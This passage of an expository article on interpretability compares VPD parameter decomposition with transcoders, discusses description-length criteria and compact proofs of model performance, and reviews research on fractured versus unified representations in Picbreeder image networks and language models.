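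They also compared VPD with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input. They replaced all four of the model's MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately) and measured the increase in loss. At the same level of sparsity, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output. This held for three measures of sparsity, including the total number of parameters in use.

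But VPD is trained to match the whole model's output, and its lead disappeared when the transcoders were trained to do the same. One set of transcoders with 16 active latents per layer increased the loss by about 0.23, against 0.42 for VPD. These transcoders had each been trained on activations from the original model, however, and they worked well only on those. When each received activations altered by the transcoders in earlier layers, sets trained this way increased the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on altered activations did badly on original ones, apparently because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. This stability is better evidence that VPD follows the model's own computation than the comparison at equal sparsity, which depends heavily on the training objective.

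### Labels, splitting and attention heads

To measure interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents and better than latents trained to match the model's output, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, which greatly improved the scores. The cutoff is defensible because removing the subcomponents below it raised the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

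The researchers also tested for feature splitting by varying the number of subcomponents available from half to four times the original. The number in use, counted here by a different criterion, stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. Transcoders used almost all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. This agrees with the argument about the lookup table. If VPD divided a two-dimensional mechanism into many narrow subcomponents, switching on several together would make the output too large and change its direction.

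A second test gives weaker evidence against splitting than the stable number of subcomponents in use. In a per-layer transcoder with 4,000 latents, 57% of the latents had more than one close match in a transcoder with 32,000. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, only 2.7% of subcomponents did. But the researchers also report low similarity between VPD runs in general, so some subcomponents may have lacked a second match because the runs found different parts.

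VPD also found units that span attention heads, which researchers have mostly studied one at a time. The model's query and key subcomponents, which determine where it attends, typically had weights in every head of their layer. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent were important on more than 96% of tokens and mainly directed attention to recent tokens. Their weights were largest in one head, but removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing other query subcomponents usually had little effect. These results support treating the pair as one functional unit. The spread of the weights alone would be weak evidence, since subcomponents cover all heads by default.

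In another causal test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its write direction to promote the letter "o", and the model began to predict surprised faces. A conventional method, training a small adjustment to the same matrix, produced the same change with fewer side effects when it used 947 examples. With only 10 examples, it disturbed predictions on nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed predictions on other text more. The researchers say they picked a favourable example.

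### Fourteen subcomponents or many more

A short list of subcomponents can be enough to predict the output correctly but omit much of the computation. Given "< u , v", the model assigned a probability of 0.547 to a closing ">". Searching for a small set of subcomponents that would still predict ">" with all the others removed, the researchers found one with 14. This set failed completely when the others were instead kept at strengths chosen by an optimiser. For the prediction of ">" two tokens earlier, after "< u", a search that allowed for such interference kept 162 subcomponents.

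The short list contained some real causes of the prediction. Removing two of its 14 subcomponents from the original model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.046. But the prediction could fail without the additional subcomponents in the longer lists, so they were not redundant.

The full decomposition has a similar weakness. The researchers measured how far an optimiser could push the model's predictions from the original ones by adjusting only subcomponents that VPD had marked as unimportant. The KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. In nats, guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so the altered model's predictions ended up much further from the original ones than uniform guesses would be.

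Perfect robustness might be too strict a requirement. Suppose a network in superposition has 100 inactive circuits, and each adds 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. The total is typically about 0.1. An optimiser that removed every negative contribution would raise it to about 0.5, even though the network isn't using any of those circuits in the ordinary sense. Requiring perfect robustness would mean counting all 100 circuits as important, so the description would no longer be short.

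VPD's evaluation limits this problem by using one strength per subcomponent for a whole batch of text, so a setting tuned to the noise on one token is unlikely to do much harm on others. This makes the failure at 320 steps harder to dismiss, but the optimiser had almost 39,000 strengths to adjust over about 65,000 tokens and may still have fitted some of the noise. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could be substantially more robust. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that people would realistically make, but say they don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

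### Grouping subcomponents by description length

One mechanism may involve several weight matrices, while each subcomponent belongs to only one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group subcomponents into full components, and here they use MDL explicitly. For k groups, they minimise

s₁(log₂ k + αr₁) + s₂(log₂ k + αr₂) + …

Here, s is the number of tokens on which at least one member of a group is important, and r is the group's total rank, or roughly its number of subcomponents. The term log₂ k is the number of bits needed to name a group to a receiver who already has the dictionary. The term αr accounts for sending the group's matrices to someone who wants to understand one input and has no dictionary. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, usually choosing among the merges that reduce the total most. It continues until one group remains,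 then goes back to the point where merging stopped reducing the total.

The hyperparameter α sets the balance between the two costs. If α is 0, the shortest description puts the entire network into one group, because naming the only group takes no bits. For two equally common subcomponents, merging shortens the description if

α < c/(1 − c) × ½ log₂ k

where c is the probability that one is important when the other is. With 10,000 groups, the thresholds are:

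| α | Two subcomponents merge if c exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 94% |

MDL gives a rule for grouping subcomponents once α is chosen, but it doesn't determine which α to use. The researchers did not tune α carefully, partly because they could interpret most subcomponents without grouping them.

The rule also uses only co-occurrence, so two subcomponents that do separate jobs could merge because those jobs often arise together, just as separate features can share a latent. The algorithm counts co-occurrence only on the same token, so it can miss mechanisms that link different tokens. For example, an induction head continues a repeated sequence by finding what followed the earlier occurrence. Its query comes from the current token and its key from an earlier one, so the subcomponents that compute them may never be important at the same position. Co-occurrence would then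 provide no basis for grouping them, even if neither did anything useful without the other.

### Which parts may a description use?

Researchers were already arguing about such choices before VPD. In *Sparsify*, a research agenda for mechanistic interpretability, Sharkey (2024) claimed that training an SAE to activate few features produces a shorter mathematical description. One reader replied that SAEs have more features than the network has neurons, and higher loss too. If higher loss were acceptable, the reader argued, training a smaller model would also give a shorter description. And if only the number of active features mattered, one could give every input its own feature, which would obviously not help.

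Sharkey answered that the description should cover the network together with its dataset. A network in superposition can perform different computations on different inputs, so a record of them all is much larger than its weights. The description grows in proportion to the dataset if it uses one feature per input, but much more slowly if the computation on each new input is a new combination of circuits it already contains. A smaller network that performed the same computations would not shorten the description much, because there would be just as many to describe.

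The reader was inclined not to share Sharkey's intuition, and doubted that the key terms were clear even informally. Someone has to decide what counts as a part, when a part is active and how to compress the resulting lists. If any computer program were allowed as a description, SAEs would probably be far from the shortest, so the result depends heavily on which parts are allowed. Sharkey conceded that he had no formal definition. He also distinguished a mathematical description, which lists objects such as active features, from an explanation, which must also give their meaning.

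VPD, which Sharkey helped to develop, answers part of this objection. A subcomponent is active if removing it would change the output, so the definition depends on the network's behaviour as well as on the code. But using rank-one matrices as the parts is still a choice. In the VPD paper, the researchers say that interpretability requires short descriptions, but that the parameters used on an input are only a proxy for the computation they want to describe. Several subcomponents may feed the same neuron, and a list of them doesn't explain what the neuron does with their sum. Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity, as the need for the frequency penalty showed, and the researchers know of no general measure to replace it.

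### Proof length as description length

Another participant in the 2024 discussion suggested treating a formal proof about a network's behaviour as the explanation and measuring the proof's length. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers, the type of network used for language models. Each had one attention head and no MLP layers, and had to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers trained 151 of these models, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

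The networks solve the task by attending much more to larger numbers, then copying the number they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, together with mathematical arguments that the guarantee is valid. They used the number of arithmetic operations in the program as the length of the proof. Four of their 102 strategies illustrate the results:

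| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Average guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention calculation itself | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

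The last column counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Trying all 16.8 million inputs requires no understanding of the network and leaves about a billion unexplained dimensions, one for each possible output on each input. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer. The researchers call this correlation suggestive, but it arises partly because they designed the shorter proofs around what they had learned about the mechanism.

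Shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees, so the shortest proof is not necessarily the best explanation. For example, an empty proof can guarantee only that accuracy is at least 0%. As with an SAE's error tolerance, one has to decide how much accuracy the description must preserve.

The guarantees also depended on how well the explanation fitted the network. Some proofs assumed that attention scores depended only on the size of the number receiving attention, which makes the matrix of scores rank-one. This was nearly true, since the largest component of the matrix was on average about 620 times as large as the next. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees in networks where the assumption was more accurate, but this accounted for at most about 41% of the variation.

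These proofs are a stricter version of VPD's adversarial test. Both test an explanation by considering the most harmful values its missing parts could take. VPD searches for those values with an optimiser and may miss them, while a proof must cover every possibility, which can greatly lower the accuracy it can guarantee. In one strategy, a standard bound on the error from simplifying a minor part of the network reduced the guaranteed accuracy to about 0.0003%. A tighter bound on the same error raised it to 63%, with a proof of similar length.

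Gross and colleagues could not always find a tighter bound. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a simpler one. Replacing them all at once introduces several small errors. These errors mostly don't reinforce one another in the actual network, but a proof that doesn't show why must allow for the worst case. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. The alternative was to multiply the matrices out in full, which makes the proof longer. The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up across a network. They also could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, although they could explain in a sentence what that part of the network does.

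They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would make the arguments shorter but less certain. *Evaluating Explanations (2025)* cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and presents the method as a way to score causal explanations from any source. These could in principle include a VPD decomposition, but the language model that VPD decomposed has four layers and includes MLPs, so small errors could combine in many more ways than in the one-layer networks that were already difficult.

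## Two networks that draw the same picture: equal outputs, different internal parts

VPD and compact proofs both start from a trained network, but another network with the same outputs may have very different parts. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of networks that draw the same picture. One network in each pair evolved on a website where people bred pictures, and the researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy its picture.

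They use the comparison to support the hypothesis that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with separate mechanisms, such as one for each side of a symmetric face. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent properties separate. These terms describe a network's weights and hidden units, not a short code for its input like the disentangled image codes discussed earlier.

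### Breeding pictures

The networks are compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs). A CPPN takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel draws one picture, which shows its output at every pixel position. A hidden unit can also be shown as a picture by colouring each pixel according to the unit's activation there.

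The units use different functions, including sines and Gaussians, which make some regularities easy to produce. For example, a Gaussian of x has the same value at x and −x, so anything computed from it alone is symmetric from left to right.

On the Picbreeder website, a user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then mutated or combined their networks to make the next 15. The networks started small, and mutations could change their weights or add units and connections. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from, and nobody set a target. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, and some also had a mouth and eyes before then.

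### Training a matching network

Kumar and colleagues studied networks that draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The evolved networks have irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. When gradient descent trained networks with this wiring, it failed to reproduce the skull from any of three random starts. The researchers therefore rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation, adding units that copy a value from layer to layer until it reaches the unit that uses it.

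They then trained a randomly initialized network with the same layers and activation functions for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels. The copies looked practically identical to the originals.

The two skull networks look very different inside. The evolved one has only 24 distinct hidden maps, and the other units repeat maps from earlier layers. Symmetry appears early, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has 12 layers of irregular patches and fine patterns that look little like a skull. Its two sides become symmetric only at the output.

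### Changing one weight at a time

The researchers also varied single weights and redrew the picture each time:

| Picture | Evolved network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink | Changes distort the skull and break its symmetry |
| Butterfly | Changes are recognisable and keep the wings symmetric | Changes often break the symmetry |
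| Apple | One weight swings the stem around the top of the apple | Changing the apple's size also changes the stem, and changing the background also changes the stem's colour |

This is a causal test, so it is stronger evidence that the skull's mouth is a functional unit than a map that merely looks like a mouth. Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to show, aiming for flattering but representative examples from both networks, and published all the others. They did not report what share of the weights in each network had a meaningful effect.

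The trained network might have orderly features that are hidden because they don't line up with single units. To check this, the researchers displayed each layer's principal components instead of its units. The maps looked slightly more organised, but far less so than the evolved network's. The researchers also changed whole columns of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on finding the right axes. The evolved network still produced meaningful variations, while the trained one produced distortions. Networks with only ReLU units had similar problems. Some of their maps contained skull shapes overlaid with fine patterns that cancelled out by the end of the network.

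### Lengths that could separate the pair

Output error and parameter count can't distinguish the networks in a pair, because both networks draw nearly the same picture and have the same architecture. The length of a code for the weights might distinguish them, since many of the evolved network's weights are 0 or 1 and take few bits. A code for the hidden maps might also be shorter for the evolved network, because the code can refer back to repeated maps and include only half of a symmetric one.

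Kumar and colleagues did not measure the description length of either network, so their paper does not show that the evolved networks have shorter descriptions. The closest comparison they cite comes from Woolley and Stanley's *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. When NEAT evolved networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing, the resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. This compares network size rather than description length, and evolution produced both sets of networks.

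Even a measured difference in length might not reflect a difference in organisation. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) uses the function y = |x| as a small example. A network can add ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and multiply the sum by a single weight k, which controls the slope on both sides. An invented fractured version multiplies the two halves by separate weights that happen to be equal. At 8 bits per weight, the slopes take 8 bits in the first network and 16 in the second. But if the code adds one bit per weight to mark whether that weight repeats the previous one, the totals are 9 and 10 bits, because the code stores the slope only once. The second network still has two weights that can change independently.

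Compression can also join properties that ought to be separate. Suppose the mouth and the eyes in a picture are both 20 pixels high. A short program can save several bits by storing the number once and using it for both, but then opening the mouth also enlarges the eyes. The left and right eyes should share a number in this way, but there is no basis in a single picture for treating the two cases differently.

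Kumar and colleagues similarly call good representation "fundamentally distinct from compression alone". The most compressed network for one skull might have no controls for making it wink or widening its jaw. They find it surprising that the evolved network has such controls without training on examples of each movement. Its ancestry may be part of the reason. If related pictures differ by a few mutations, a code for the whole family could describe each one as a small change to its parent, and a weight that controls the mouth would then be useful. The shortest description of the family might therefore have a separate part for the mouth, even if the shortest description of the final skull did not.

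### Training for compressible maps

A later paper, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), made compressibility part of the training. The researchers trained networks to draw the butterfly while a second network, an autoencoder, compressed their hidden maps. The autoencoder reduced each map of 65,536 values to two numbers and then reconstructed it. The training penalised the drawing network for the reconstruction error as well as for errors in the picture. The researchers standardised each map first, so the network couldn't lower the penalty by shrinking its activations. They also updated the autoencoder using only the quarter of each map that it reconstructed best, so that it wouldn't learn to fit irregular patterns.

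In successful runs, the maps became more regular and more often symmetric, but the results varied with the random seed. The network also had many redundant units. A second version, which compressed a layer's activations at each pixel to four numbers, produced many maps that emphasised the butterfly's main shape. Both versions drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than a network without the penalty.

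We would expect this redundancy when the penalty applies to each map separately, since a hundred copies of one simple map are as easy to reconstruct as a single copy. If one code described all the maps together, repeats would add little to its length, but the network still wouldn't have to keep its parts independent. The two numbers per map are also only a small part of the description. The decoder's last layer alone has 128 × 65,536, or about 8.4 million, weights, far more than the drawing network. The experiment therefore shows that pressure towards compressible maps can make them more regular, but it doesn't measure total description length or use it to compare the evolved and trained networks.

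Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether the pressure helps a network generalise. They trained small transformers on half of the division problems modulo 97 and measured how long accuracy on the other half took to reach 99%. The median run took 98,000 steps with ordinary weight decay and 8,000 when an autoencoder also compressed the attention patterns. The learned regularities may not explain all of this kind of improvement, because in some versions an autoencoder with fixed random weights made training two to three times faster.

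### Networks with equally many weights

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tried to recover orderly networks by pruning. When two units in a layer have very similar maps, their method removes one, retrains the network, and repeats. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343. At 8 bits per weight, the dense network takes about 43,800 bits and the pruned one about 4,600, including the bits that record which weights remain. The remaining maps were more often symmetric.

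To replace human judgement of the sweeps, Do and colleagues changed each non-zero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. With the same number of weights, three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, butterfly and apple, while the new method scored above 0 on all three. A simple code that counts weights and their positions would give all these networks about the same description length.

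The score has two weaknesses, however. A weight that has no effect on the picture passes the test, so a high score can reflect robustness rather than a useful control such as the mouth weight. And a network that no longer draws a recognisable picture scores 0 regardless of how it is organised, so the zeros may partly reflect failed drawings.

Do and colleagues also found that the score peaked at a different network depth for each picture. They could roughly predict the best depth from how well the picture compressed as a PNG file. More complex pictures tended to need more layers. PNG compression measures the compressibility of the target picture, not of the network.

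### Forgetting as a test

Lehman and Stanley, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, looked for a practical consequence that doesn't depend on whether a map looks tidy. They repeatedly trained a network on part of its input range, first towards a variation of the original pattern and then back again, and measured forgetting by how much the output changed on the rest of the range. For |x|, this could mean changing the slope using only positive inputs and then checking the negative ones. The evolved image networks and hand-built |x| networks showed substantially less forgetting than networks trained from scratch. Training new networks to imitate the orderly representations also reduced forgetting.

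The orderly network has an advantage on variations that suit it, and the researchers deliberately chose such variations. For example, a network with one weight that opens the mouth can easily learn to draw an open mouth. Lehman and Stanley predict that incompatible or overly large changes will break the network's organisation. They also point out that the same data can support several equally good representations. Between −1 and 1, |x| could be part of a repeating triangular wave, and the natural control might then be the wave's frequency instead of the slope.

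### An unusual search and three pictures

Three pictures are a small sample, and the process that produced them was unusual. People may have preferred pictures whose offspring varied in interesting ways, and so selected networks with useful controls. The pictures also came from CPPNs, so a fairly simple CPPN is guaranteed to be able to draw them, which is not true of a photograph. Do and colleagues therefore consider the earlier evidence limited. Their method also found some organisation in other images, but the results were weaker for natural scenes, and those images have no evolved network for comparison.

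The pairs differ in more than the use of gradient descent. NEAT grew its networks gradually, and *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes another built-in bias in Picbreeder, whose initial networks fed brightness into hue and saturation. Colour therefore tended to follow the shapes in the picture from the start. Wiring also seems to matter. When Do and colleagues kept the evolved wiring in layered form but trained the other weights from random values, some symmetric maps appeared, though the result was fragile.

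Human selection may not be essential for producing less fractured networks. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI agents chose the pictures. One skull they evolved changed smoothly when its network was perturbed, and that network was less fractured than one trained directly by gradient descent. A single skull is limited evidence, and the agents may have learned human preferences from their training data.

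### From pictures to language models

Kumar and colleagues use the CPPN as an analogy for a large model, in which the whole picture represents everything the model can do. Their evidence about large models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. By the paper's argument, we can't tell from GPT-4's correct answers whether it has one mechanism for addition or several that now give the same result. Inconsistent answers are also only indirect evidence of separate mechanisms, because a shared mechanism could receive a faulty input in one of the two cases.

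*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as a gap between observation and intervention, since two representations can give the same outputs but respond differently when changed. Studies that intervene on a model are therefore more informative than test scores. For instance, the shared addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B look more unified than fractured.

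Sheppard and colleagues consider the evidence on language models mixed. They count the orderly curves for days and character counts as evidence of good representations. As evidence against them, they cite a result in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after prompt changes that did not alter the meaning. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and rarer ones in fragments. Nobody has an evolved language model with the same outputs for comparison, and the hints from small networks about the effect of scale conflict. Kumar and colleagues think a network trained on many skulls might represent their symmetry once. But when Do and colleagues trained one network to draw three pictures, it lacked the organisation they had found in single-picture networks.
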